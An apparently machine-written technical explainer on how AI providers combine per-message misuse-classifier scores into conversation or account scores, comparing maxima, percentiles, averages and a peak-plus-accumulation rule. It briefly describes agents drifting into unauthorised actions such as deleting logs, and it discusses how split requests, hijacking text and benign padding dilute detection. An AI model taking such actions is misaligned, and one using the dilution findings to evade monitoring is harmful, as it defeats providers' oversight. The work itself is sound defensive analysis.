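# Combining per-message misuse scores into a score for a whole trajectory or account

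## Why message scores have to be combined, and the two ways it goes wrong

Companies that offer AI models to the public run automated classifiers to look for misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A classifier typically reads one message and returns a number. But the company has to make decisions about people and organisations, such as whether to warn a customer, send a case to a human reviewer or close an account. So it also needs a rule that combines many message scores into one score for a conversation or an account. The rule can be as simple as taking the highest score or as complex as a trained model, and it largely determines which misusers the company catches and how many innocent customers it disturbs.

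### What a classifier returns for one message

OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its free moderation model, describes a typical output. For each text or image, the model returns a true-or-false flag overall and one for each of thirteen categories of content. It also returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category, where a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs there. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film gets about 0.86 for violence, 0.38 for graphic violence and 0.0005 for "illicit", the category for advice on illegal acts. A provider that cares about one kind of misuse can use that category's score as the message score.

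The war film also shows that a classifier can be right about violent content when nobody has done anything wrong. OpenAI therefore tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that a refusal can itself be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. It also says that policies built on the scores may need recalibration because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. Methods that sum or average the scores have the same problem.

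Classifiers also make plain errors. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The model scores 0.950 for sexual content but 0.747 for "illicit" and 0.725 for its violent subcategory, in tests from the model's release in September 2024. Some benign messages will therefore score high, which matters much more for a person who sends ten thousand messages a month than for one who sends ten.

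Scoring scales also differ. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) have a language model rate suspicion from 1 to 10 and take the mean of several ratings. Scores on either scale need not be calibrated probabilities. A rule that adds scores treats two messages at 0.4 as equivalent to one at 0.8, even though they may not be equally worrying.

### Why the provider needs one score per account

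Enforcement falls on accounts. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers who use its API, describes a deployed example. It covers models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which grades dangerous capabilities. If suspicious activity in a customer's traffic "exceeds defined thresholds", OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to these models. For customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI also acts on single requests, so it makes decisions about both messages and accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate security research.

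Since GPT-5, OpenAI has applied a similar procedure to hazardous information more generally. It sorts requests by risk level. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

Who counts as "the account" depends partly on the developer. An organisation that builds an app on OpenAI's models may serve many thousands of end users as a single OpenAI customer. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that the organisation attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a stable string for each end user, such as a hashed email address. It lets OpenAI restrict only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, when it might otherwise cut off the whole organisation. The identifiers do not carry over between interfaces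 or sessions, so the developer has to pass the same value each time for a user's messages to be grouped together.

OpenAI gives no aggregation formula or threshold values in this documentation. The word "repeatedly" hints at a count, as does an older notice in which OpenAI told users that their conversations had "multiple flags" for possible risk. But "exceeds defined thresholds" fits almost any rule. OpenAI reports an enforcement step to a developer through a record called a safety case, which has fields for the entity concerned, the type of notice (warning or deactivation) and the reason, but not for a score.

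Microsoft comes a little closer in the documentation for its Azure monitoring dashboard. The dashboard shows developers an "abuse score" from 0 to 1 for each user, along with the number of abusive requests and their share of the total. Microsoft says a model produces the score by analysing each user's requests and behaviour, but does not explain how the model weighs them. Elsewhere it says its abuse monitoring considers the frequency and severity of harmful content, among other things. Outsiders therefore know the inputs and outputs of these systems, but cannot check how the inputs are combined.

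Besides enforcement, the other reason to combine scores is that evidence of misuse may be spread across many messages, none of them conclusive. Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. In the harmful transcripts, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the overall goal. The median length of this stretch was two messages when outside text had hijacked the agent, and ten when a user had split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. A reviewer who sees only one of those ten messages may have little evidence of misuse.

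### Notation and error rates

Write s_1, s_2, …, s_n for the message scores of one trajectory (the ordered messages of one conversation or agent run) or of one account (all messages that the provider can attribute to one user, across conversations). An aggregation rule A is a function that turns this list into one number, A(s_1, …, s_n). The provider flags the trajectory or account when

A(s_1, …, s_n) ≥ θ,

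where θ is the account threshold, or the trajectory threshold when the list comes from one conversation. Some rules also use a message threshold τ, which decides whether a single message counts as suspicious: s_i ≥ τ. The examples below use scores between 0 and 1.

Three rates describe how well such a rule works.

- Recall is the share of misusing accounts or trajectories that the provider flags: the probability that A(s_1, …, s_n) ≥ θ, given misuse.
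- The account-level false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts or trajectories that the provider flags: the same probability, given innocence.
- The message-level false positive rate is the share of benign messages that score at or above τ.

The last two are easy to confuse, and a good value for one doesn't imply a good value for the other. A classifier vendor can measure the message-level rate on a set of unrelated messages, but the account-level rate also depends on the rule, θ and how many messages people send.

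Recall means little without the false positive rate, since a provider can reach 100% recall by flagging everyone. Pramod and colleagues therefore maximise detection while limiting false positives to 10% of benign trajectories. They avoid the F1 score, a common blend of precision and recall, because it depends on the share of harmful cases in the data, and misuse is far rarer in real traffic than in a benchmark. Suppose 1,000 out of a million accounts misuse a service, and a rule has 90% recall and a 1% account-level false positive rate. The provider would flag 900 misusers and 9,990 innocent users. At the benchmark's 10% false positive rate, it would flag 99,900 innocent users, too many for a review team to handle.

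Recall defined this way gives a late flag as much credit as an early one. Pramod and colleagues object because stolen data can't be retrieved, so they count a flag only if it falls within the harmful stretch. By that stricter measure, all 17 monitor set-ups they tried did poorly on the split-up requests, including set-ups that looked strong on conventional measures. The order of events matters a great deal when deciding whether to stop an agent mid-run, but may matter less when deciding whether to close an account.

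### Dilution and noise accumulation

In a simplified example, a user sends three harmful messages that each score 0.9, and every benign message scores 0.02. Two obvious ways to combine the scores are to average them or add them up.

| Account | Messages | Average score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 harmful, 7 benign | 10 | 0.284 | 2.84 |
| 3 harmful, 97 benign | 100 | 0.046 | 4.64 |
| Innocent, light use | 100 | 0.020 | 2.00 |
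| Innocent, heavy use | 1,000 | 0.020 | 20.00 |

Dilution is the drop in an aggregate score, or in its power to detect misuse, when benign messages are added to the same harmful ones. The harm is identical in the first two rows, but the average drops from 0.284 to 0.046. With θ at 0.1, the provider flags the first account and misses the second. A person can produce such a history without trying to hide anything, by misusing a model once and otherwise using it for homework and recipes.

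Noise accumulation is the rise in an innocent user's aggregate score simply because the user sends more messages. In the last row, a heavy user who has done nothing wrong has a summed score of 20, more than four times that of the misuser with 100 messages. Any fixed θ low enough to flag that misuser also flags the heavy user. Dividing the sum by the number of messages would fix this but reintroduce dilution.

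Dilution is defined in terms of the power to detect, so it also covers a less obvious case in which benign messages raise the sum, here from 2.84 to 4.64. Detection depends on the excess over an innocent account of the same length, which stays at 3 × (0.9 − 0.02) = 2.64 however long the history grows. But benign scores vary, and if they are independent, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of messages. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per message, the sum for an innocent account has a standard deviation of about 0.3 over ten messages and about 3.2 over a thousand. The same three harmful messages therefore raise the sum by eight standard deviations in the short history and by less than one in the long one. Correcting θ for the volume of traffic removes the average rise but does not restore the lost power to detect.

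*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) tested defences on user histories of 10 to 400 queries. A simple defence that inspected only a user's most recent queries performed worse when benign queries filled the history. A defence that kept the most suspicious queries from the whole history, up to 30, retained what the paper calls "non-trivial precision". It therefore matters which scores a rule selects, as well as how it adds them up.

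Both problems get worse as the unit of enforcement gets larger. If an organisation sends no safety identifiers, OpenAI may act against the whole organisation. OpenAI does not specify whether it also combines scores across the organisation, but if it does, n counts the messages of all its end users. One person's three harmful messages might then be combined with a million benign ones, and the errors on those million messages would all count against the same customer. Safety identifiers reduce both problems, even before a combining rule is chosen, by shortening the list of scores.

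### Two limits that no rule removes

Sometimes the harm exists only in the combination of messages, while every single score stays low. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give this a formal definition under the name conversational risk accumulation. Take a session of turns t_1, …, t_n, each turn being a user's message together with the model's reply, and let s_i be a risk score computed from turn t_i alone. The session shows conversational risk accumulation if all of the following hold:

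1. the session as a whole violates the policy;
2. every turn looks low-risk by itself, so that max(s_1, …, s_n) < τ;
3. some score G that takes account of the earlier turns does reach its own threshold, so that G(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}) ≥ θ for at least one turn i.

The definition covers both an easy case and an impossible one. With τ at 0.5, eight turns scoring 0.4 each pass the turn-level check, but their scores sum to 3.2, compared with 0.16 for eight ordinary turns at 0.02. A sum or an average would catch that session. If the eight harmful turns instead score 0.02 each, the list of scores is identical to an innocent user's. A receives only the list, so it must return the same number for both, and no threshold or amount of training on scores alone can separate them.

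The missing information is in the text, so the provider has to recover it when scoring messages, before combining the scores. Some of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested read the whole conversation so far each time they score a message, and others read only the current message. Mishra and colleagues had a language model read 240 eight-turn sessions from start to finish. Half were harmful and half were benign sessions on matching topics, and the model ranked every harmful session above every benign one. The sessions came from templates, which probably made them easier to tell apart than real conversations. The researchers also consider this judge too slow and costly for routine use and propose a small learned model instead. Still, the result shows that the full text of a session can contain clear evidence that is missing from a list of isolated message scores.

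The second limit is attribution, because a rule can combine only the messages that the provider can link to one user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that monitors that score one context at a time cannot detect misuse that is visible only across many accounts.

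## Taking the maximum or a high percentile

The simplest rule scores an account by its most suspicious message:

A(s_1, …, s_n) = max(s_1, …, s_n).

In the earlier example of three harmful messages at 0.9 among benign messages at 0.02, the maximum is 0.9 whether the account has 10 messages, 100, or a million. An innocent account scores 0.02 however many messages it has. When scores are this consistent, the maximum avoids both dilution and noise accumulation, but both problems return with real benign scores because they vary.

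### The same as flagging any one message

Putting a threshold θ on the maximum of an account's n message scores is the same as flagging the account as soon as any one message reaches θ, so the message threshold τ and the account threshold θ become a single number. A provider that blocks a conversation at the first suspicious message is using the maximum rule, even if it never computes a maximum. Pramod and colleagues note this equivalence for their monitors, so their conventional detection results, which don't account for when a flag was raised, are results for the maximum.

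The maximum is easy to compute. The provider stores one number per account, replaces it when a higher score arrives, and can show a reviewer the exact message responsible. Additional benign messages cannot lower the maximum. For the same reason, a false alarm raises it permanently unless the provider counts only recent messages, such as those from the last 30 days.

### What a long history costs an innocent user

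Let a be the message-level false positive rate, and suppose an innocent account sends n messages with independent scores. Each message stays below the threshold with probability 1 − a, so all n stay below it with probability (1 − a)^n. The account-level false positive rate is therefore

1 − (1 − a)^n.

With a per-message false-positive rate of a = 0.001, the provider flags about 1% of innocent accounts that send 10 messages, 9.5% of those that send 100 and 63% of those that send 1,000. When this percentage is small, it is close to the number of messages times a, so an innocent user who sends twice as many messages is about twice as likely to be flagged. To keep the percentage at 1% for accounts with 1,000 messages, the provider would need to lower a to about 0.00001.

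Researchers at OpenAI and MIT met this problem when they measured emotional use of a chatbot. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), they mostly counted a whole conversation as positive if any message triggered a classifier, and pointed out that long conversations would produce more false positives. As a correction they proposed to ask how often a random sample of K messages would contain at least one of the m flagged ones. For a conversation of N messages, with N at least K, the adjusted score is

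1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K),

where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K = 10, one stray flag counts as 1 in a conversation of 10 messages and as 0.1 in a conversation of 100. But three genuine flags lose weight too, from 1 to 0.27, and to 0.03 in a conversation of 1,000. The correction removes noise accumulation by bringing dilution back. In the researchers' own data it lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat relative to everyone else's and left the overall pattern alone, and they reported uncorrected scores for simplicity.

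### Why the threshold has to rise

The other remedy is to keep the maximum and raise the threshold for busier accounts. To hold the false positive rate at α for an account with n messages, the provider needs a per-message false positive rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/n), which is roughly α/n. The threshold must therefore move further into the tail of the benign scores as n grows.

How much further depends on the shape of that tail. Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that one score exceeds μ + tσ falls off roughly as e^(−t²/2). The highest of n scores tends to lie near the point that only about one score in n exceeds, where n × e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives

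t ≈ √(2 ln n).

The benign maximum therefore grows roughly as μ + σ√(2 ln n), and the threshold has to rise with n to stay above it. Between 10 and 10,000 messages, √(2 ln n) only doubles, from 2.1 to 4.3, while the noise in a sum of scores grows about 32-fold.

It still lowers recall. Suppose harmful messages score on average 4 standard deviations above the benign average, with the same spread as benign ones, and a misuser sends three of them. The table lists thresholds in standard deviations above the benign average.

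| Messages in account | Innocent accounts flagged at a fixed threshold of 3.09 | Threshold that keeps this at 1% | Recall at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 3.09 | 99% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.72 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.26 | 78% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 4.75 | 54% |

If the threshold is fixed, recall stays at 99% or more at every volume, but innocent users are flagged. If the threshold rises with volume, innocent users are protected, but the provider misses nearly half of the misusers with 10,000 messages. These misusers' maximum scores are no lower than before, but they are less useful for distinguishing misusers from innocent users, which is dilution in the broader sense.

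The loss in recall depends heavily on how far harmful messages score above the benign average. If they score 6 standard deviations above it, recall is still above 99% with 10,000 messages. At 2 standard deviations, recall is only 36% with 10 messages and about 1% with 10,000. Unless a provider sets separate thresholds by volume, it has to choose which users are most affected by errors.

### The trade-off in a working classifier

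Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, measured both sides of this trade-off within single prompts. Their detectors are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations at each token (a word or part of one). A probe has to combine many token scores into one, much as a provider combines message scores. They chose every threshold on short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts padded with code. The benign padded prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

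| How the probe combines token scores | Long attack prompts missed | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Trained with the weighted average, run with maxima | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Trained and run with maxima | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Trained and run with maxima, 20 heads | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
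| Highest average over any 10 tokens | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |

The probes that use maxima add up the highest value of each of several learned scores, called heads, so they work much like the plain maximum. They caught nearly every attack that the averages missed. But a threshold that flagged 0.3% of short benign prompts flagged 7.76% of long ones, and with 20 heads the rate rose from about 1% to 82%. A fixed threshold flags more benign prompts as they get longer because their maximum score tends to rise. Some of the increase may also come from the padding itself, since the added code could contain passages that look suspicious.

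The researchers selected the probe that averages over short windows of tokens and takes the highest average for further tests. A single stray token barely moves a window's average, but a harmful passage can raise it substantially because it usually fills the window. A provider could do the same with runs of consecutive messages, though this would help only if harmful messages tend to occur close together. A provider shouldn't apply the percentages to accounts, because few users send close to 900,000 messages and neighbouring tokens have far more in common than neighbouring messages.

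### Correlated messages

The formula 1 − (1 − a)^n assumes that errors on different messages are independent, which is rarely true in real accounts. Someone who asks one question about malware analysis usually asks several. Suppose an account has 1,000 messages in 100 conversations of ten, and the classifier flags either all ten messages in a conversation or none. The account then has only 100 independent chances of a false alarm. At a = 0.001, the provider flags 9.5% of such accounts, compared with 63% if the errors on all 1,000 messages were independent.

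Innocent users also differ in how often their messages score above the threshold. Suppose that 1% of them write crime novels or work in security, and that a tenth of their messages score above it, while other innocent users' messages never do. The average message-level rate is again 0.001. After 1,000 messages each, the rule has flagged almost all of that 1% and no other innocent users. This is far fewer people than the formula predicts, but the false alarms fall on the same people every time.

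Positive correlation of either kind makes the formula an overestimate. A provider that doesn't know the correlation knows only that the true rate lies between a and n × a, so it has to measure the rate on whole innocent accounts. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, likewise resamples whole runs to estimate the uncertainty of its results, because the steps of one run are correlated. Correlation is probably even stronger for monitors that reread the entire conversation before scoring each message, since consecutive scores are then based on mostly the same text.

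Misusers' scores are correlated too, and this lowers recall. In the example with 1,000 messages, three independent harmful messages gave 78% recall. If the classifier always catches all three or misses all three, recall drops to 40%, the same as for a single harmful message.

### Ceilings and refusals

A threshold can't usefully be set above the highest possible score. Pramod and colleagues point out that if a share φ of benign transcripts contains a message with that score, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least φ. The problem grows with the number of messages. If one benign message in 10,000 gets the top score, 9.5% of innocent accounts with 1,000 messages will contain at least one such message. Averaging several ratings per message makes the scale finer but doesn't raise the maximum score.

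Two of their monitors, which judged the content of the conversation, ran into this limit on transcripts in which outside text tried to hijack an agent. No threshold brought the false positive rate below 63% for one or 86% for the other, against a target of 10%. In the benign transcripts, the agent had read the malicious instruction and ignored it, so each transcript still contained an alarming message, and taking the maximum kept that message's score. A monitor that read the same text but rated only the agent's actions reached 99.7% recall within the 10% false positive target. Both kinds of monitor used the same aggregation rule, so the difference came from what the message scores measured.

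Refusals cause a similar problem, because nothing later in a transcript can lower its maximum score. The researchers made copies of harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where it originally complied. Monitors that rated the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models. These flags are false alarms when the score is used to decide whether to stop an agent, but a refused request may be the evidence needed when deciding whether to review a user's account.

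### High percentiles

The maximum rests on one score, so one bad estimate can decide the outcome. It is also not always the most accurate choice. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared methods for detecting failed runs on 13 datasets, some of arithmetic problems and some of agent tasks. The maximum was best or tied for best on only three, though it still did reasonably well on the agent tasks. A high percentile is a less extreme alternative. The 95th percentile of n scores, sorted from lowest to highest, is the score at position 0.95 × n, rounded up. With 100 messages, this is the sixth-highest score.

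He and colleagues chose the 95th percentile for an experiment on 108 pairs of agent runs. In each pair, one run carries out an ordinary computing task, while the other starts the same way and then drifts into something unauthorised, such as deleting logs. A language model rated every step from 0 to 1 on how far it departed from the agent's role (r), the user's goal (g) and the available evidence (e). The researchers combined these ratings into one step score, √(r² + g² + e²). They thought the mean of the step scores might dilute a brief but critical peak and the maximum might be too sensitive to a single misjudged step, so they used the 95th percentile as a compromise. They acknowledge that it is still somewhat sensitive to the highest scores.

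He and colleagues report results as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen drifting run scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. With the 95th percentile, AUC was 97.67%, 97.45% or 98.86%, depending on which of three models gave the ratings. When the step score used only one of r, g and e, AUC ranged from 77.94% to 98.38%. These tests vary the ingredients of the step score and keep the percentile fixed, so they don't show how much the percentile contributed. He and colleagues say the 95th percentile behaved more consistently across models than the alternatives, but these tests don't check that claim either.

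The runs were also too short to tell the rules apart, averaging 4.92 steps. With five scores, 0.95 × 5 rounds up to position 5, so the 95th percentile is the maximum. Some software instead interpolates between neighbouring scores, which typically gives 80% of the highest plus 20% of the second-highest. With either method, the experiment provides little evidence about accounts with hundreds of messages.

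He and colleagues contrast their results with an AUC of 73.49% for the best of nine other single-step measures, and credit the improvement to r, g and e. Part of the improvement may come from aggregation, because the 73.49% reflects how well a measure ranks individual steps, including early steps that are identical in both runs of a pair, where no measure can beat chance. In a separate experiment on live monitoring, they flagged a run if any step raised an alarm, which works like taking the maximum score.

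The two rules behave very differently on long histories. The 95th percentile reaches θ exactly when more than 5% of the messages score at or above θ. One such message is enough in a history of fewer than 20, but six are required at 100 messages and 51 at 1,000. In the example with three harmful messages at 0.9, the 95th percentile is 0.9 for any account of up to 59 messages. At 60 messages it drops to 0.02, the score of an innocent account, and stays there as more benign messages arrive, whereas the average falls gradually.

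In return, the 95th percentile flags far fewer innocent users. With a = 0.001 and independent messages, the maximum flags 2% of innocent accounts that send 20 messages, while the 95th percentile flags about 0.02%. At 100 messages, an innocent user would need six false alarms to be flagged, which happens to about one account in a billion. The 95th percentile doesn't protect a novelist or security worker who has a tenth of their messages above the threshold, because a tenth is more than 5%, and sending more messages makes the flag more certain for them.

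With a higher percentile, a history can be longer before the score misses a few harmful messages, but there is still a limit. The 99th percentile equals the maximum for histories of up to 99 messages, but it misses the three harmful messages in a history of 300. Any fixed percentile below 100 acts as the maximum on short histories and as a test of the share of suspicious messages on long ones.

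## Averages and the share of flagged messages

A provider can average the scores, or calculate the share of suspicious messages directly instead of testing it through a percentile. Both methods put accounts of any size on one scale, but harmless messages dilute the effect of harmful ones.

### Definitions, and what k harmful messages add

The mean is the sum of the message scores divided by their number:

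(s_1 + … + s_n) / n.

The flagged share is the number of messages that score at or above the message threshold τ, divided by n. It equals the mean of the scores after each is replaced with 1 if it reaches τ and 0 if it doesn't. With τ at 0.5, a message scoring 0.6 counts as much as one scoring 0.99. Ignoring that difference loses information, but it helps when the scores are not calibrated probabilities.

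A weighted mean gives some messages more influence than others:

(w_1 s_1 + … + w_n s_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n).

A recency-weighted mean gives later messages larger weights. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), a paper on detecting attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, examines a version in which turn i of n has weight w_i = 1 + (i − 1)/(n − 1), so the weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last.

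Suppose k of an account's n messages are harmful and score h on average, while the benign ones score b on average. The plain mean is then

b + (k/n)(h − b).

The harmful messages therefore raise the mean in proportion to k/n. In the earlier example, with three harmful messages at 0.9 and benign ones at 0.02, they add 2.64/n to the mean. At a threshold of 0.1, the provider flags the account if it has at most 33 messages and misses it if it has more. Harmful messages that the classifier catches also raise the flagged share in proportion to k/n. If the classifier catches all three and has a message-level false positive rate of 0.001, the expected share in a history of 1,000 messages is about 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for an innocent account.

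Weighting by recency changes the average little. For n messages, Corll's weights add up to 1.5n, so the last message has a relative weight of 1.33/n and the first has 0.67/n, compared with 1/n in a plain mean.

### Comparing accounts of different sizes

An innocent user's average score does not rise as they send more messages, but it does become steadier. If benign scores are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the mean of 10 scores has a standard deviation of about 0.032, and the mean of 1,000 has one of about 0.003. A threshold of 0.1 is then 2.5 standard deviations above the innocent average for a user with 10 messages and 25 for a user with 1,000. A mean with a fixed threshold therefore produces false alarms mostly for people who have sent only a few messages, whereas the maximum produces them mostly for busy users.

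The flagged share clearly has this problem, since one false alarm among five messages gives a share of 20%. A provider can require a minimum number of messages before it applies the rule. It can also add, say, 100 imaginary benign messages to every account. This lowers the five-message account's share to about 1%, while an account with 50 flags in 1,000 messages only drops from 5% to 4.5%.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* compares a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with people who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on some day. For each user, the paper reports the proportion of conversations that activated a classifier for a given emotional cue. A count of activated conversations would have been higher for the heavy users just because they talked more. Their proportions were generally higher too, so the number of conversations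 can't explain the whole difference.

Averages also catch steady, low-level misuse. Suppose a misuser's messages average 0.05, compared with 0.02 for innocent users, with the same standard deviation of 0.1. Each message is only weak evidence of misuse, and the misuser's highest score is only slightly above an innocent user's. But the difference in means is about one standard error of the user's average after 10 messages, and more than nine after 1,000. More traffic makes misuse easier to detect in this case because the extra messages are harmful too.

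As with the percentile, though, a long history also makes a false alarm more certain for a security researcher whose innocent messages average 0.05.

Whether an average can replace a judgement of the whole conversation depends on what the provider is measuring. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that when a language model rated each exchange in mental-health conversations separately, the average closely tracked ratings of the full conversations. The ratings concerned the chatbot's replies, and a chatbot that handles distress badly probably does so repeatedly, so an average can capture the problem. A user who asks for something dangerous once in a month of ordinary work is much harder to detect with an average. The researchers acknowledge that scoring exchanges separately leaves out how earlier context changes their meaning.

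### Measured dilution

The plain averaging probe that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini missed 13.69% of short attack prompts, compared with the 99.13% of long ones reported above. It also missed 63.32% of conversations that began harmlessly and became malicious over several turns. Dilution doesn't explain all of the increase from short prompts to these conversations, because the probe they selected for further work, which averages only over short windows, missed 26.25% of the conversations and 8.58% of the short prompts.

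Kramár and colleagues' learned weighted average missed 9.98% of short attacks and 87.88% of long ones. This kind of average bases each token's weight on its content, which delays dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each of three harmful messages has 100 times the weight of a benign one, together they have 23% of the total weight in a history of 1,000 messages, but only 0.03% in a history of a million. Training can make the weights more selective. When they trained a probe that uses this kind of average on long prompts as well, it missed only 1.34% of long attacks and flagged 1.17% of long benign prompts, but the training cost 22 times as much.

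*DataShield* (2026) reports similar results for finding risky passages in the data used to fine-tune language models. Its method combines token scores into a score for each segment of text, then masks the riskiest text within a fixed budget. On all four models tested, averaging left the most harm, summing left less and taking the maximum left the least. For one model, the harm figures were 31.4, 23.2 and 18.6 respectively. The paper attributes the weaker results to dilution when averaging and a bias towards long segments when summing.

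However, longer text does not always hurt an average. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compares ways of detecting false statements in a language model's answers. The researchers raised the limit on answer length from 256 to 1,024 tokens, and the maximum had a higher AUC than the mean at every limit tested.

| Model | Mean, shorter answers | Maximum, shorter answers | Mean, longer answers | Maximum, longer answers |
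|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.851 | 0.861 |
| 12 billion parameters | 0.669 | 0.750 | 0.728 | 0.849 |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.753 | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.788 |

The gap grew on the two larger models, but on the two smaller ones the mean became more accurate as the answers got longer, probably because the longer answers contained more evidence as well as more filler. Longer text dilutes the mean only when the harmful share of the text falls.

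### The weighted-average ceiling

Corll objects to averages for a different reason. He considers a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a language model and allows or blocks each request. To stay fast and cheap, the proxy matches text patterns instead of calling another language model. It gives each turn a score between 0 and 1.

Corll calls his result the weighted-average ceiling. If every turn has the same score s, then

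(w_1 s + … + w_n s) / (w_1 + … + w_n) = s (w_1 + … + w_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) = s.

Whatever the weights, adding more turns with the same score doesn't change a weighted mean. A conversation with 20 turns at 0.5 scores 0.5, as does one with two such turns. If the threshold is 0.7, the proxy lets both through. A weighted mean can't exceed the highest individual score, so repeated misuse alone can't push it over a threshold that no single turn reaches.

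The proof is correct, but it doesn't support Corll's claim that a conversation with a suspicious pattern in every turn gets the same score as an otherwise clean conversation with one suspicious turn. With his weights, four turns at 0.5 score 0.5, while three clean turns followed by one at 0.5 score 0.17. The mean therefore distinguishes persistent suspicion from an isolated match. But like the maximum, it can't exceed the highest turn score, so it fails to distinguish a short run of suspicious turns from a long one, even though the long run is stronger evidence.

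The problem also depends on the threshold. Corll tried the recency-weighted mean on nine handwritten attacks. Five scored between 0.3 and 0.5 although every user turn matched a pattern, so the proxy missed them at its threshold of 0.7. A threshold of 0.25 would have caught all five and still let through the conversation that scored 0.17. These nine cases don't show how many innocent conversations the lower threshold would have stopped, but using it would have made the comparison fairer.

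### Corll's alternative: peak plus accumulation

Corll's formula starts from the highest turn score and adds to it:

score = peak + 0.45 × (matching turns / n) + 0.15 × (categories − 1) + bonuses.

The proxy caps the result at 1 and blocks the request if it is at least 0.7. The parts are as follows.

- The peak is the maximum turn score. Each turn's score is the sum of the weights of the pattern categories it matches, up to 1. An attempt to change the model's role has a weight of 0.5, for example, and a false claim of authority 0.3.
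- A matching turn is any turn with a score above zero. Corll calls the factor of 0.45 the persistence factor.
- Categories is the number of different pattern categories found anywhere in the conversation. With none or one, this term is zero.
- The bonuses are 0.2 if the scores rise strictly over at least the last three turns, and 0.7 if at least three consecutive pairs of user messages are nearly the same.

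For example, four turns might score 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, with the two matches in different categories. The peak is 0.5, half the turns match and there is one extra category, so the score is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.875 and the proxy blocks the request. The table compares this with other cases. Unless stated otherwise, all matches are in one category and no bonus applies.

| Conversation | Recency-weighted mean | Corll's score | Blocked at 0.7? |
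|---|---|---|---|
| 4 turns, only the last matches, at 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.41 | No |
| 4 turns, only the last matches, at 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.61 | No |
| 4 turns at 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.5, two categories | 0.23 | 0.88 | Yes |
| 4 turns, all at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |
| 20 turns, all at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Yes |

### Does it accumulate evidence?

When every turn scores s, Corll's formula gives s + 0.45, up to the cap of 1, however many turns there are. This is why the last two rows of the table have the same score. The formula has a ceiling, as the weighted mean does, but 0.45 higher. Corll nevertheless describes the formula as accumulating evidence instead of averaging it, and compares it to the cumulative sums that statisticians use to detect changes in a process.

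The reason is that the share of matching turns is itself an average. It rises with each matching turn, unless every turn already matches, and falls with each clean one. With a peak of 0.5, one category and no bonuses, the proxy blocks the request only if at least four-ninths of the turns match. Four matching turns out of nine give 0.5 + 0.45 × 4/9 = 0.70, so the proxy blocks the request. Four out of ten give 0.68, so it lets the request through, even though the evidence of an attack is the same and the conversation has only one more harmless turn. At least two-thirds of the turns have to match with a peak of 0.4, and at least eight-ninths with a peak of 0.3.

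The overall score never falls below the highest turn score, so one turn at 0.7 or more is enough to flag a conversation of any length. The formula works like the maximum when a turn has a high score, but when all the scores are moderate, the outcome depends on the share of flagged turns.

The category term does accumulate, because a category counts from its first match onwards. If a long history contains one accidental match in each of three categories and the highest scores 0.5, the total is at least 0.5 + 0.30 = 0.80, even if the other thousand messages are harmless. Corll designed the formula for single conversations. If a provider applied it to whole accounts, noise would accumulate through both this term and the peak. The bonus for near-identical messages reaches 0.7 without any pattern match, so the proxy could also block someone who keeps resending a slightly edited prompt.

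A provider that uses the formula with a learned classifier should count a turn as matching only if its score reaches τ, rather than whenever its score is above zero. The above-zero test works for text patterns because they find nothing in most messages, but a classifier gives nearly every message a small positive score. If an innocent user's messages all scored 0.02, the above-zero test would count every one of them as matching, and the user's total would be 0.47.

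### What the evaluation measured

Corll tested the formula on 10,654 conversations. It caught 534 of 588 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 benign conversations, or 1.20%. About 82% of the flagged conversations were attacks, but that share depends on how common attacks are, and they made up 5.5% of the test set. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, then with the same error rates, about 7% of flagged conversations would be attacks.

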